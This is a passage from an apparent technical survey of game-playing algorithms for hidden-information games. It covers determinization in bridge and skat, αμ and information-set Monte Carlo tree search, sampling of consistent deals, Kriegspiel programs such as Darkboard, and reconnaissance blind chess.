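| D: a line that works either way | Wins | Wins | 100% | 100% |

In line C, the declarer will later have to guess which opponent holds the queen. But each sampled deal specifies where the queen is, so the solver always makes the winning play. It uses one strategy when West has the queen and another when East does, although a real declarer cannot tell the two cases apart and has to use the same strategy in both. The program therefore rates C and D as equal and picks one at random.

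The same fault makes a program undervalue information, because it solves each sampled deal with every card visible. It can also distort the bidding. Cazenave and Ventos (2019), in *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*, give the example of a declarer with K-J-10-7 of spades in one hand and A-9-8-6 in the other. With the cards face up, the declarer always takes four spade tricks. In practice, taking all four depends on guessing which opponent has the queen, so a contract that looks certain may fail half the time.

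Long and colleagues point out that strategy fusion leads to a bad move only if a later choice depends on something hidden and a better alternative is available now. Without line D, the program would still overrate C, but choosing it would be no worse than choosing A or B. Even so, GIB's most common type of mistake on the 180 test problems was failing to combine chances the way D does.

### Non-locality

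The other fault, *non-locality*, arises because the right move can depend on parts of the game tree that play can no longer reach. Long and colleagues illustrate it with a tree much like this one. An opponent draws a card, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and looks at it. The opponent can then end the game, winning with the good card and losing with the bad one, or play on. If the opponent plays on, the player has to guess which card it was and wins if the guess is right.

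If the opponent plays on, their card must be bad, because an opponent with the good card would have ended the game and won. A player who notices this wins every time. A program that uses determinization still deals the good card in half of its samples, so each guess is right equally often and the program chooses at random.

Coin Toss also involves non-locality, because the right guess depends on the sale prices. In the formula for beliefs, O(h) is zero for the history with the good card. A program given this value could avoid the mistake, but in a real game only the opponent knows O(h).

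Skat programmers partly get round this by writing inferences into their programs by hand. Edelkamp (2026), in *Inner-Learning*, extracted 122 such rules from an existing program. A rule added from an expert's strategy notes is that a defender who throws a ten on a trick they cannot win does not have the ace of that suit, because they would have played the ace first. Correcting three errors in the old code and adding 17 rules raised the program's win rate in self-play from 84.65% to 85.84%. The share of deals it won from all three seats rose only from 65.6% to 65.8%. Many of these rules exclude hands that the laws of the game allow, based on assumptions about how people play. An opponent who knew these rules could mislead the program with an unusual discard.

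### Keeping several plans open

Cazenave and Ventos's algorithm, αμ (alpha-mu), deals with both faults for the declarer. In a small example, three layouts of the hidden cards are equally likely, and a defender can play high or low. After a high card, the declarer can choose card X, which wins only in layout 1, or card Y, which wins in layouts 2 and 3. After a low card, the declarer can win only in layout 1.

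Against a defender who knows the layout, X is a better answer to a high card than Y, even though Y wins in two layouts out of three. The defender will play high in layout 1 and low in the other two, so a declarer who plans to use Y will never win, while one who plans to use X wins in layout 1 whatever the defender does.

αμ records the results of each plan as a row of ones and zeros. The options after a high card are 100 (X) and 011 (Y), and after a low card the only useful option is 100. At the defender's turn, the algorithm combines each option on one side with each option on the other and keeps the lower number for each layout:

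- 100 combined with 100 gives 100
- 011 combined with 100 gives 000

The algorithm discards 000 because 100 is at least as good in every layout. A search that kept only the option with the best average after the high card would have discarded X too early and found no way for the declarer to win.

αμ reduces strategy fusion further when it looks ahead through more of the declarer's own moves before turning the cards face up. When it looks ahead only one move, it is the same as determinization. Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998) had already reported large gains from such methods in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*. On a large set of bridge problems, determinization solved 66% and their best algorithm solved over 95%. They also used the algorithm to find five errors in the textbook the problems came from.

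This still assumes that the defenders can see every card. Ginsberg thinks the assumption is reasonable for most deals because defenders signal to each other about their hands, and because after the first few tricks people defend more accurately than they play as declarer. But the assumption rules out deception. In one of Cazenave and Ventos's examples, a program throws away a king because a defender who saw all the cards would always capture it with the ace. A real defender might not play the ace in time, so the king was worth keeping.

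### Why it works anyway

The faults seem to matter much less in ordinary play than in problem sets, which contain unusually many deals in which they affect the result. When Ginsberg used a method related to αμ to improve GIB's play as declarer, it gained only 0.1 international match points per deal, compared with a gap of about 1.5 between an average club player and an expert.

To find out why determinization does so well, Long and colleagues generated small artificial games and matched it against equilibrium strategies computed with CFR. Each player had eight possible private situations at the start, and each game lasted eight moves. The researchers varied three properties of the games:

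- *Leaf correlation* is the probability that the choice at the last move makes no difference to the result.
- *Bias* is how often these settled endings favour one particular player.
- The *disambiguation factor* measures how fast play shrinks the information sets, from 0 if they never shrink to 1 if they shrink to a single member at once.

In the artificial games, whenever a player is about to move, each of that player's information sets splits in half with a probability equal to the disambiguation factor. Each half may then split again with the same probability, and so on. With a factor of 0.6, a large set halves 1.5 times per turn on average. In bridge, a trick to which both defenders follow suit halves the declarer's set nearly twice.

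Determinization did worst when leaf correlation was low. In such games the last moves often decide the result, and with the cards face up it always looks possible to choose them correctly later, as in line C. Bias had little effect.

Determinization's advantage over random play increased with the disambiguation factor, that is, as information sets shrank faster. But its losses against equilibrium play were greatest when the factor was in the middle of the range. When the factor is near 1, the game soon has no hidden information left, and determinization plays almost perfectly. When it is near 0, luck matters so much that even random moves lose relatively little.

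Long and colleagues measured disambiguation factors of about 0.6 and leaf correlations between 0.8 and nearly 1 in real games of skat and hearts. In artificial games with similar values, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, determinization lost only about 0.1 points per game to an equilibrium strategy and scored about 0.4 more than random play.

The researchers also checked the last three tricks of skat, which are short enough for CFR. About 15% of games were still undecided at that point. In 3,000 of these, determinization lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with the CFR solution. Because the loss applies only to undecided games, it comes to about 11 points over a typical tournament of 180 deals, while the standard deviation of a player's score is 778.

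Kuhn poker has a disambiguation factor of 0 and a leaf correlation of 0.5. In this game, a second player who uses determinization does as well against an equilibrium opponent as an equilibrium player would, winning an eighteenth of a bet per game. Against an opponent who exploits its strategy, it loses a sixth of a bet per game. Long and colleagues did not measure how much determinization would lose to such an opponent in skat, so their results explain its success against ordinary opponents better than they show that it is hard to exploit.

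### One tree for the whole information set

Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, attack strategy fusion in a different way. Ordinary *Monte Carlo tree search*, the method behind many Go programs, plays thousands of simulated games from the current position and gradually builds a tree of the moves it has tried. It favours moves that have done well while still giving neglected ones a chance. One common rule is to choose the move with the highest value of

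average result + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where n is how often the search has tried the move, N is how often it has reached the point where the move is available, and c is a constant, 0.7 in Cowling and colleagues' experiments. The second term is large for moves with few trials.

When a program combines this search with determinization, it builds a separate tree for each sampled deal. Information set Monte Carlo tree search builds a single tree, whose nodes stand for what the searching player knows. For each simulated game, the program samples a new deal, follows only the branches that are legal in that deal, and updates the tree with the result.

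In Ginsberg's example, the simulations that follow line C now all reach the same node, whether West or East has the queen. Each guess from there wins half the time, so C gets its true value of 50% and the search ranks D above it. Sharing the tree also avoids repeating the same work for every deal.

A defender's legal moves depend on a hidden hand, so the node for that defender's turn needs a branch for every card the defender might hold. With 24 unseen cards, a defender about to lead has 12 to choose from, but the node may need 24 branches. Cowling and colleagues adjust the formula so that N counts only the visits on which the move was legal. Otherwise the search would waste time on moves that are rarely legal.

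The new method did better than determinization in two board games with hidden pieces. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which players race to get rid of their cards, the two methods did about equally well, partly because the shared tree had far more branches.

Non-locality remains a problem for Cowling and colleagues' search. It treats all members of the information set as equally likely, so it would still guess at random in the game with the good and bad cards. The shared tree also averages the value of an opponent's move over all the hands the opponent might hold, so the simulated opponent plays only legal cards but otherwise chooses as if they had not looked at their hand.

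Lisý, Lanctot and Bowling (2015) offer an alternative called Online Outcome Sampling, a form of Monte Carlo CFR that runs during play. It overcomes non-locality and approaches an equilibrium as it gets more time. They found that information set Monte Carlo tree search can become easier to exploit with more time.

A program can also learn from playing games. *From Imitation to Interaction* (2026) tests this in Schnapsen, a small trick-taking game. A simple neural network trained to imitate a program that samples hidden cards could not beat search-based opponents. The same kind of network did much better when trained by reinforcement learning on the results of its own games. In tests that varied how far the opponent looked ahead, this second network played best when combined with a deeper search.

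### Finding deals that fit the record

All the sampling methods need deals consistent with what has happened so far. After the failure to follow suit described earlier, fewer than 1 in 20 random deals of the 24 unseen cards fit, and further failures can make suitable deals much rarer. Consistent deals in trick-taking games are still much easier to find than consistent histories in the artificial game with hidden switches, where finding even one means solving a satisfiability problem.

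Solinas and colleagues also show that a program can efficiently list every history that fits the public record exactly when the number of these histories never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the length of the record, such as its cube. "Efficiently" here refers to how the work grows as games get longer. Skat and hearts meet the condition because the number of possible deals has a fixed upper limit, but that limit is too high for a real computer to list them all.

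To construct one deal, Solinas and colleagues use a *maximum-flow* algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network of pipes with limited capacities. Suppose the unseen cards are three hearts, one club and two diamonds, and two players have three cards left each. The first player has shown that they have no diamonds and the second that they have no clubs. The network has three layers of pipes:

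1. A pipe runs from the source to each suit, with a capacity equal to the number of unseen cards: three for hearts, one for clubs and two for diamonds.
2. A pipe runs from each suit to each player who could still hold it.
3. A pipe runs from each player to the drain, with a capacity of three, the number of cards in that player's hand.

A flow of six units places every card. In the only such flow, the first player gets two hearts and the club, and the second player gets one heart and both diamonds. The program can give the first player any two of the three hearts, so there are three possible deals. Without the network, it might give all three hearts to the first player and be left with a club that nobody can take. Standard algorithms find such a flow quickly even for a full deck.

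To sample deals fairly, Solinas and colleagues start from one valid deal and run a *Gibbs sampler*, a procedure that repeatedly makes small random changes to the deal. At each step, one player gains a card of one suit and loses a card of another, and swaps among the other players restore the correct totals. The sampler then compares how likely the old and new deals were to lead to the observed play. If the new deal was more likely to, the sampler always accepts it. If it was half as likely, the sampler accepts it with probability one half and otherwise keeps the old one. A small correction accounts for some deals having more neighbours than others.

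In the long run, the sampler visits each history in proportion to its probability. The formula for beliefs divides by a sum over every history in the set, but the sampler uses only the ratio of two beliefs, and the sum cancels out. The program therefore never has to list the set or compute its size. It can sample a single player's information set in the same way if it treats that player's cards as public.

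Solinas and colleagues tested the sampler on Oh Hell, a trick-taking game in which players predict how many tricks they will win. They used it to estimate the average result of the rest of the game when all players follow known strategies. In one setting, 544,320 histories fitted the public record, and the sampler produced a good estimate from 400 samples of 20 steps each, or 8,000 steps in all. Its estimates were nearly as accurate as those from exact random samples, which required listing the whole set first.

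The test measured the accuracy of these estimates rather than playing strength, and the sampler had the advantage of being given every player's strategy. Solinas and colleagues also haven't proved how many steps it needs in general. With a full 52-card deck, more than 10^61 histories can fit the public record in Oh Hell, which is far too many to list for comparison.

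## Kriegspiel: sets too large to list

Kriegspiel is chess in which neither player sees the opponent's pieces. Both players know the starting position, so the information sets begin with a single member and grow as unseen moves accumulate, whereas the sets in bridge start large and can only shrink. By the middle of a Kriegspiel game, the sets are far too large to list, so a program has to choose its moves without examining most of their members.

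### What the referee announces

Each player has a board with only their own pieces on it, and a referee, nowadays usually a computer, keeps a third board with the complete position. Players propose moves to the referee. The rules have several versions. Favini (2010), in *The dark side of the board*, describes those of the Internet Chess Club, where most games take place:

- If a move is illegal, the referee tells the player who tried it, who then has to try another. The opponent doesn't find out.
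- After a capture, both players learn the square and whether the victim was a pawn or a piece, but not what captured it.
- After a check, both learn its direction: along a rank, a file, the longer or shorter diagonal, or from a knight.
- Before each turn, both learn whether the player to move could capture something with a pawn. Such a capture is called a *pawn try*.

After White's first move, Black's set has 20 positions. Suppose Black replies by moving a pawn to d5, and the referee announces that White has a pawn try. White must then have a pawn on c4 or e4, so the set shrinks from 20 positions to 2. White has 23 legal moves if the pawn is on c4 and 31 if it is on e4. Two of the 54 results are the same position, with pawns on both c4 and e4, so White's next move increases the set to 53 positions before the referee's next announcement.

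Illegal attempts also shrink the set, and they don't use up a turn. If a rook tries to cross the whole board and the referee rejects the move, there is probably an enemy piece in the way. The player can then try shorter and shorter moves until the rook captures it. Favini notes that a rejected move is usually uninformative once the opponent has moved again. Information from a capture lasts longer, because the opponent has one piece fewer for the rest of the game.

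Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian (2005), in *Game-Tree Search with Combinatorially Large Belief States*, estimate conservatively that more than 10^13 positions fit a player's observations twenty moves into a game. If that means twenty unseen moves, the set has grown about 4.5-fold per move on average, even after the umpire's announcements. Favini's thesis puts a typical middlegame set at about 10^27 positions, which looks too high because its estimate for the arrangements of one side's pieces is only about 10^25. Even 10^13 positions are too many for a complete search. Parker and colleagues' program could evaluate about 350 positions in 30 seconds, and at that rate it would need 27,000 years to evaluate them all.

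### Why one position is hard to check

In bridge, a program can easily check whether a deal belongs to the information set. Kriegspiel positions are harder to check, because a position can have the right number of pieces and fit the latest announcement but still be impossible.

Suppose the referee rejected a rook move on move 12 because an enemy piece was in the way. In any position in the set, that piece must have had time to move from the rook's path to its current square, unless it has since been captured, and it must not have caused a check or pawn try that the referee never announced. The other enemy pieces also need possible routes, and the opponent has only one move per turn to share among them all. To check whether a position belongs to the set, a program therefore has to find a complete history that leads to it, which according to Parker and colleagues takes exponential time in the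 average case. The artificial game with hidden switches posed the same kind of problem.

### Four ways to draw a sample

Parker and colleagues chose moves by determinization. They used GNU Chess, an ordinary chess program, to search the sampled positions. What they varied was the source of the positions:

1. *All-observation sampling* generates random histories from the start of the game and keeps those that fit everything the player has observed.
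2. *All-observation sampling with a pool* saves positions that it has already shown to be consistent, and applies the usual two-step update to them after each unseen move.
3. *Last-observation sampling* makes up positions that fit the latest announcement and ignores everything before it.
4. *Hybrid sampling* uses the pool while it is large enough, and makes up any shortfall with last-observation positions.

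The first method quickly becomes impractical. If one in three of the opponent's possible moves fits each announcement, only about one random history in 3.5 billion fits all of the first twenty announcements.

Keeping a pool of positions avoids starting again each time, but a surprising announcement can rule out every position in it. If an announcement fits one position in 50,000, an information set of 10^13 positions would still have 200 million left, while a pool of 20,000 would most likely have none.

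### A branching tree or a graph that fills up

Parker and colleagues analysed whether it is harmful to fill the gap with positions that may be impossible. They did the analysis under two opposite assumptions and got opposite answers.

In the first analysis, the game is a tree in which every history leads to a different position. Each player has b possible moves, and one in c of the opponent's moves fits what the player observes. After i moves, half of them by the opponent, the information set has about (b/c)^(i/2) members. The chance that a random position belongs to it is (1/c)^(i/2), which soon approaches zero. Positions chosen to match only the last observation are then nearly all impossible, and adding them to the sample only adds noise.

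The second analysis takes into account that chess has a limited number of positions, n, so different histories increasingly lead to the same positions as the game goes on. The more histories lead to a position, the more likely it is that at least one of them fits the record. If moves led to random positions, that chance would be roughly (b/c)^(i−1) ÷ (n−1)², until it reached 1.

The lone king from the first worked example shows the effect on a small scale. A randomly picked square has a 12.5% chance of being a possible location after one unseen move, 39% after two and 77% after three. With each unseen move, a guess that ignores how the king moved is more likely to be consistent.

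| Sampler | If the tree keeps branching | If the graph fills up |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | Time grows exponentially | Time levels off |
| Pool | Sample becomes too small, play becomes nearly random | Quality levels off above random play |
| Last observation | Nearly random play | Improves as the game goes on |
| Hybrid | Worse than the pool | Best |

Real chess lies somewhere in between. A move shifts only one piece, or two in castling, so positions mix much more slowly than the second analysis assumes. Parker and colleagues predicted a small advantage for the hybrid, although some of them doubted it and thought the program should instead spend the time looking for more positions that fit the whole record.

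### How the samplers played

Each program had 30 seconds per move. When the pool grew beyond 20,000 positions, the program cut it to 10,000, which was still far more than it could evaluate.

| Match | Wins | Losses | Draws | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last observation v random player | 39% | 0% | 61% | 559 |
| Pool v random player | 63% | 0% | 37% | 560 |
| Hybrid v random player | 65% | 0.5% | 35% | 558 |
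| Pool v last observation | 31% | 0% | 69% | 190 |
| Hybrid v last observation | 38% | 0.5% | 61% | 190 |
| Hybrid v pool | 13.3% | 10.7% | 76% | 1,669 |

Parker and colleagues report that the hybrid won 24% more often than the pool program (13.3% of games versus 10.7%). With draws counted as half a win, the hybrid scored only about 51%. In the 400 games that had a winner, it won roughly 43 more than it lost. That difference is just over two standard errors, so the advantage is probably real but small.

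Parker and colleagues take this as support for the second analysis, but there are other possible explanations, and the matches don't show which is right. The pool program plays a random move whenever its pool is empty, and the hybrid never has to. Favini also points out that the pool is tiny compared with the information set and gets new positions only from those it already holds, so it loses variety, and adding fresh positions helps even if some are impossible.

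The last-observation sampler won no games against the pool, which shows that a program shouldn't forget everything before the last announcement. But a program may not need to know how each position came about. A record of captures and the last few announcements might preserve much of what matters.

### Solving for the history

Parker and colleagues looked for consistent histories by depth-first search, which tries moves in order from the start of the game and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. An early wrong choice can take many moves to lead to a contradiction. *Information Set Generation in Partially Observable Games* (Richards and Amir, 2012) gives the example of a card that the dealer puts face down and turns over much later. If the search picks the wrong card, it may explore every possible continuation up to the point where the dealer reveals it.

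Their alternative treats the history as a constraint satisfaction problem, much like a crossword. Each past move is a blank to fill in, and the program can start anywhere:

1. For every turn, list the moves that fit what the player observed.
2. Pick a turn and fill in one of its possible moves.
3. Work out what that move requires of earlier turns and implies for later ones, and cross out moves that no longer fit.
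4. Repeat until the history is complete or some turn has no moves left. In the second case, try again with different choices.

In the card example, the program can fill in the deal as soon as it considers the later observation. Richards and Amir tested the method on Racko (a card game), Battleship and a bidding game, with 30 seconds per position. The method found consistent histories in every version they tried. Depth-first search found none in 19 of 20 versions of Racko, where a player may face more than ten billion possibilities.

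These tests did not include Kriegspiel. *Parallelizing Information Set Generation for Game Tree Search Applications* (Richards, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) describes a parallel program that generated Kriegspiel histories and ran over 500 times faster on 1,024 processors. If the work grew 4.5-fold with each unseen move, that speedup would allow only about four more moves. *Modeling Uncertainty* (2025) returns to constraint-based methods, for programs that must play many different games without special knowledge of any of them.

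A complete history is also more useful than a position. A program can replay the history to reconstruct what the opponent knew at each decision, and use this to estimate how likely the opponent's moves were (Richards, 2012, *Reasoning and decisions in partially observable games*).

### Mates that work in every position

Near the end of a game, few enough positions may remain for a program to prove that it can force checkmate. Russell and Wolfe (2005), in *Efficient Belief-State AND-OR Search, with Application to Kriegspiel*, search for such proofs. "Belief state" here means the list of possible positions, without probabilities, since a forced mate has to work in every position on the list, however unlikely. The player needs only one good move at each turn (OR), but the plan must then work for every possible reply and announcement (AND).

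Older methods handled the whole list at every step. Russell and Wolfe's method builds the plan incrementally, looking at individual positions in the list. If a plan fails in the second of ten possible positions, the search can reject it without examining the other eight. This was at least a hundred times faster on the hardest problems in their collection of Kriegspiel mates.

Favini solved some endings completely by working backwards from checkmate. The results guarantee the fastest mate in the worst case, even against an opponent who can see everything. But mates can take much longer than in ordinary chess. In *The Dark Side of the Board*, a review of the thesis, Hartmann (2011) gives the longest mate with a bishop and knight against a lone king as 89 moves, compared with 33 in chess. This is longer than the 50-move rule allows, since a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture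 or pawn move.

### One board for the whole set

For the rest of the game, Paolo Ciancarini and Gian-Piero Favini at the University of Bologna avoided sampling. The first version of their program, Darkboard, summarises the information set in a single board called a *metaposition*. Each square carries a mark for every type of enemy piece that could be there, and another if it could be empty. After an unseen move, Darkboard marks all the squares each enemy piece could have reached. After an announcement, it erases the marks that are no longer possible. For example, after a check along a file, it erases the enemy king's mark from every square inconsistent with that check.

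The main board takes up just 64 bytes and never excludes the true position, but it includes many impossible ones because it treats each piece separately. After White's first move, each white pawn could be on the second, third or fourth rank. Choosing one of these squares for each pawn gives 3^8 = 6,561 arrangements, but only 17 are possible because White has moved at most one pawn.

Darkboard also records how long ago it last received information about each square, and it treats squares with old information as dangerous. When it looks ahead, it predicts one referee response to each move instead of searching the dozens that are possible.

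In 2006, this version played 5,724 games on the Internet Chess Club, winning 52% and losing 31%. Its best rating, 1814, put it among the site's top 20 Kriegspiel players. It also beat an improved version of Parker and colleagues' sampling program 6–2 at that year's Computer Olympiad.

### Simulating the referee

The second version of Darkboard uses Monte Carlo tree search. Ciancarini and Favini (2009), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Techniques in the Game of Kriegspiel*, first tried inventing an arrangement of the enemy pieces and playing random moves from there. The resulting program won less than 2% of its games against the metaposition program. The invented pieces seldom protected each other as a real player's would, and random moves almost never produced a coordinated attack. The simulations also tended to make little progress, because a Kriegspiel game, unlike a game of Go, can continue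 for a long time without any.

Their solution was to simulate what the referee would say and leave out the enemy position that would cause it. In one example, pushing a pawn from b4 to b5 has a 35% chance of producing no announcement, a 30% chance of a pawn try and a 35% chance of being illegal. The value of the move is

0.35 × value if silent + 0.30 × value if there is a pawn try + 0.35 × value if illegal

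Darkboard estimates these chances from rough probabilities for what stands on each square and from rules of thumb, such as a 99% chance that the opponent will recapture. The most successful variant evaluated only the immediate result of each move plus any exchange of captures, and left longer plans to the search tree. It was rated over 100 points above the metaposition program and won about three times as many games as it lost, although its knowledge of strategy was little more than counting pieces. With one to four seconds per move, predicting the next announcement accurately mattered more than running long simulations. With more time, simulations of ten moves improved considerably, so this variant's advantage may not last on faster computers.

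### Assuming a perfect opponent or a random one

These programs must also make an assumption about how the opponent will play. Chess programs expect the best reply, which works well when both players see everything. Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian (2006), in *Overconfidence or Paranoia?*, compared two extreme assumptions in Kriegspiel. Their *paranoid* program assumes the true history is the worst one in its sample and the opponent will always play the most damaging move. The *overconfident* program assumes the opponent moves at random, and averages the results. Unlike determinization, both must choose one move for all the histories they cannot tell apart.

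The paranoid approach works poorly in large information sets. If one move wins in thousands of histories and loses in one, and another never wins or loses, the paranoid program chooses the second. In Kriegspiel, nearly every move loses in some history, so the program can rate all moves as equally bad.

| Moves searched ahead | Histories sampled | Overconfident: wins v random | Paranoid: wins v random | Overconfident v paranoid |
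|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,683 | 48% | 5% | 8% won, 1% lost |
| 2 | 321 | 50% | 29% | 19% won, 5% lost |
| 3 | 67 | 32% | 22% | 16% won, 14% lost |

"Moves" here are moves by either player, and the programs had 30 seconds for each. When two random players met, each side won about 6% of the time, so the paranoid program that searched one move ahead played no better than a random player. Searching deeper didn't always help, partly because it left time to examine far fewer histories.

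The overconfident assumption, that the opponent moves at random, is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose the opponent has ten possible moves, and each is the best one in a tenth of the histories. A sensible opponent will then seem to move at random to a player who can't tell the histories apart.

Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian (2010), in *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games*, tested this explanation by hiding some of the moves in simpler games. With nothing hidden, the two programs did about equally well. As more moves were hidden, the overconfident program generally gained an advantage. The paranoid program did better in a few versions of kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits, when players had only two choices per turn and could see most moves.

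In the same 2010 tests, the overconfident program also beat the hybrid sampler when it searched one or two moves ahead. The two nearly tied when it searched three moves ahead, whereas in the 2006 tests it had lost 18% of the games at that depth and won only 10%. None of these programs tries to find an equilibrium. An overconfident program could do badly against an opponent who sets traps, because it assumes the opponent will spring them only by chance.

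### Where Kriegspiel programs stand

The match results above are all from 2010 or earlier, and the opponents were mostly weak programs. Hartmann still ranked Darkboard as the strongest Kriegspiel program in 2011. It had won the only two Kriegspiel tournaments in the first 15 Computer Olympiads, in 2006 and 2009, and played above the average human level. According to Favini, the best human players were still winning consistently.

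Few Kriegspiel matches have been published since then, so Darkboard's rating is a poor guide to what a program could achieve today with neural networks and equilibrium-based search, which have been far more successful in other forms of chess with hidden pieces.

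## Reconnaissance blind chess: choosing where to look to keep the set small

In Kriegspiel, players learn about the enemy pieces mostly from captures, checks and rejected moves, but reconnaissance blind chess lets each player look at part of the board before every move. The size of the information set therefore depends largely on where the player chooses to look, and good programs usually keep it small enough to list. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (JHU/APL) created the game for research and has run several tournaments for programs.

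### One look before every move

The pieces start and move as in chess, but neither player sees the other's. reconchess' *Rules of Reconnaissance Chess*, the rules that come with the game's software, divide each turn into three steps:

1. If the opponent has just captured something, the player learns on which square.
2. The player picks a square and sees everything in the 3×3 block around it. The opponent never learns where the player looked.
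3. The player moves or passes, then learns whether the move worked, where the piece stopped and whether it captured anything, but not what it captured.

A player wins by capturing the king. If a rook, bishop or queen runs into an unseen enemy piece, it captures that piece and stops there. Most other illegal moves waste the turn.

Nobody announces checks, so surprise attacks are much more promising than in Kriegspiel. *Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Clark, 2021) shows a game in which White moved the queen to g8, where Black could have captured it. Black looked at the block around d2 instead of g8 and could only narrow the queen's position to 25 squares. On the next turn, the queen captured Black's king. In another game, the same program tried a similar raid, but the opponent saw the queen and took it.

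### Choosing the block that leaves the fewest boards

An obvious way to choose a block is to minimize the expected number of boards left after the look. The program sorts its list of possible boards into groups that would look the same in that block. If there are N boards and a group has n members, the look will show that group's pattern with probability n/N and leave n boards, assuming that all boards are equally likely. The expected number left is therefore

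sum of n² over the groups ÷ N

When Black first chooses where to look, there are 21 possible boards, because White may have made any of 16 pawn moves or 4 knight moves, or passed.

| Block | Boards it would identify exactly | Boards left otherwise | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 to d3 | 8 | 13 | (8 × 1² + 13²) ÷ 21 = 8.4 |
| d2 to f4 | 7 | 14 | (7 × 1² + 14²) ÷ 21 = 9.7 |
| d6 to f8 | 0 | 21 | 21 |

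The block from b1 to d3 does better because it also shows whether the knight has left b1. The order reverses if White opens by moving the king's pawn to e4 half the time and makes each of the other 20 choices equally often. The block from d2 to f4 then leaves 5.6 boards on average, compared with 10.6 for the block from b1 to d3.

Markowitz and colleagues tested the rule with equally likely boards by playing five simple programs against one another, with 50 games per pairing. The first looked and moved at random and passed a quarter of the time. The second kept a single guess at the position. The third listed every possible board and looked where the expected number remaining was smallest. The fourth tried to predict the opponent's move and looked there. The fifth could see the whole board. All but the random program chose their moves with Stockfish, a very strong chess program.

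The program that chose where to look to keep the set small averaged 181 possible boards before each look. For the program that looked at random, the set grew so fast that memory ran out after six turns.

The opponent's behaviour also affects the size of the sets. In a separate test, the set-minimizing program faced random players that passed with different frequencies, and its sets were generally larger when the opponent passed more. A look can reveal a piece on its new square, but it can almost never confirm that nothing has moved. Passing therefore hides information, though the player who passes gives up a turn.

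### What the opponent may have seen

The figure of 181 counts only the possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces. A second count also includes where the opponent may have looked. The opponent has 36 useful choices per turn, since a block centred on an edge square shows nothing that a neighbouring block doesn't. The player never finds out for certain which one the opponent chose, so after n turns the second count is larger by a factor of about 36^n. After seven turns, that factor is about 78 billion, even for a player who knows where every piece is.

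Markowitz and colleagues estimate that the second count, which covers combinations of boards and opponent looks, averages 1.3 × 10^68 over whole games. The longest games dominate this average. On the tenth turn, after nine looks by the opponent, 181 boards would correspond to about 1.8 × 10^16 combinations. The estimate is rough because the opponent learns nothing new from many looks, and it leaves out what the opponent learns by moving.

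The first count determines how much memory a program needs to track the pieces and how many boards it has to evaluate before it moves. The second matters when the program needs to predict what the opponent will do. In the game with the queen on g8, White could have known where all the pieces were and still not known whether the raid was sound, because that depended on where Black would look.

An equilibrium calculation must account for the second count, because an opponent who has looked in different places can act differently. In *The Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess Tournament of NeurIPS 2022*, Gardner, Perrotta and colleagues (2023) consider poker's methods impractical here because a subgame would often include much of the whole game. Even a search limited to the histories in the player's own information set would grow exponentially.

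### Smaller sets and better play

The set-minimizing program and the program that predicted its opponent's moves both kept a list of all possible boards and chose their moves in the same way. They differed only in how they chose where to look. The predicting program took up to 512 boards that the opponent might have faced, found Stockfish's five best moves on each, and looked at the block where the strongest moves were most likely to end.

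This program beat the set-minimizing one 45–5, even though its sets were considerably larger against most opponents. It was better at noticing strong moves, which are also the most dangerous ones to miss. The advantage depended on opponents that played like Stockfish, as the set-minimizing program did. It drew all 25 of its games as White against the program that saw everything, whose moves were completely predictable, but lost all 25 as Black. Markowitz and colleagues conclude that even a player with perfect information should vary its moves in this game.

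Tournaments have produced similar results. Gardner, Lowman and colleagues, in *The First International Competition in Machine Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, report that the two best programs of 2019 reduced the number of possible boards less than some of their rivals did. The 2022 figures from Gardner, Perrotta and colleagues show how loose the connection is:

| Program | Final rank | Median number of boards after looking |
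|---|---|---|
| StrangeFish2 | 1 | 32 |
| Fianchetto | 2 | 20 |
| Kevin | 3 | 16 |
| Châteaux | 4 | 21 |
| SomeRegret | 10 | 13 |
| trout | 11 | 214 |
| attacker | 12 | 11,356 |

The winner had more than twice as many boards to consider as SomeRegret, which kept the smallest sets and finished tenth. But all of the top programs stayed below 35 boards, so a player does seem to need reasonably small sets. Clark found the same tendency in 98,000 earlier games between non-random players, where the chance of winning generally fell as the set grew. The largest set in a typical game had 4,869 boards. The link between larger sets and losing may partly reflect that weak players both lose more often and look in worse places.

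### Learning which boards are likely

A program can also estimate how likely each board is. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller trained a neural network to do this on 582,450 recorded games (*Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, 2024). The information sets averaged 1,100 boards. Some players had no sensible way of choosing where to look, so the researchers limited the sets to 5,000 boards.

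The network turns the player's last 20 turns of observations into a list of 512 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. It does the same for each board in the set. During training, it sees the observations together with the true board and a false one, and receives a penalty of

max(0, distance to the true board − distance to the false board + 1)

The penalty disappears once the true board is at least 1 closer to the observations than the false one. After training, a short distance means the board is likely.

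In games not used for training, the network ranked the true board first in 52.91% of cases and in the top half of the set in 98%. A similar network trained to label single boards as true or false ranked the true board first in 48.82%. The effective size of a set must therefore often be far smaller than the number of boards in it. But the network also receives the opponent's name, and some opponents are much easier to predict than others. It picked the right board 93% of the time against attacker, which follows a few fixed scripts, and 39% against StrangeFish2.

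To use the distances in play, Bertram and colleagues convert them into weights proportional to e^(−distance ÷ t), where t controls how much the program trusts the ranking. Suppose three boards have distances of 10, 20 and 30:

| t | Weight of first board | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 99.9% | less than 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 50 | 40% | 33% | 27% |

The program chooses where to look by much the same rule as before, but uses these weights instead of the number of boards. To choose a move, it has Stockfish evaluate each candidate on every board and takes the weighted average.

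A moderate setting, t = 10, gave the best results and put the program fifth on the public leaderboard. With t = 1, the program practically ignores every board except its first choice, which is wrong nearly half the time. With t = 50, it ignores most of what the network has learned, and it lost many more games to the opponent attacker. The tests involved few games, so they are better evidence for a moderate setting than for the exact value of 10.

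### Two captures and a quiet move

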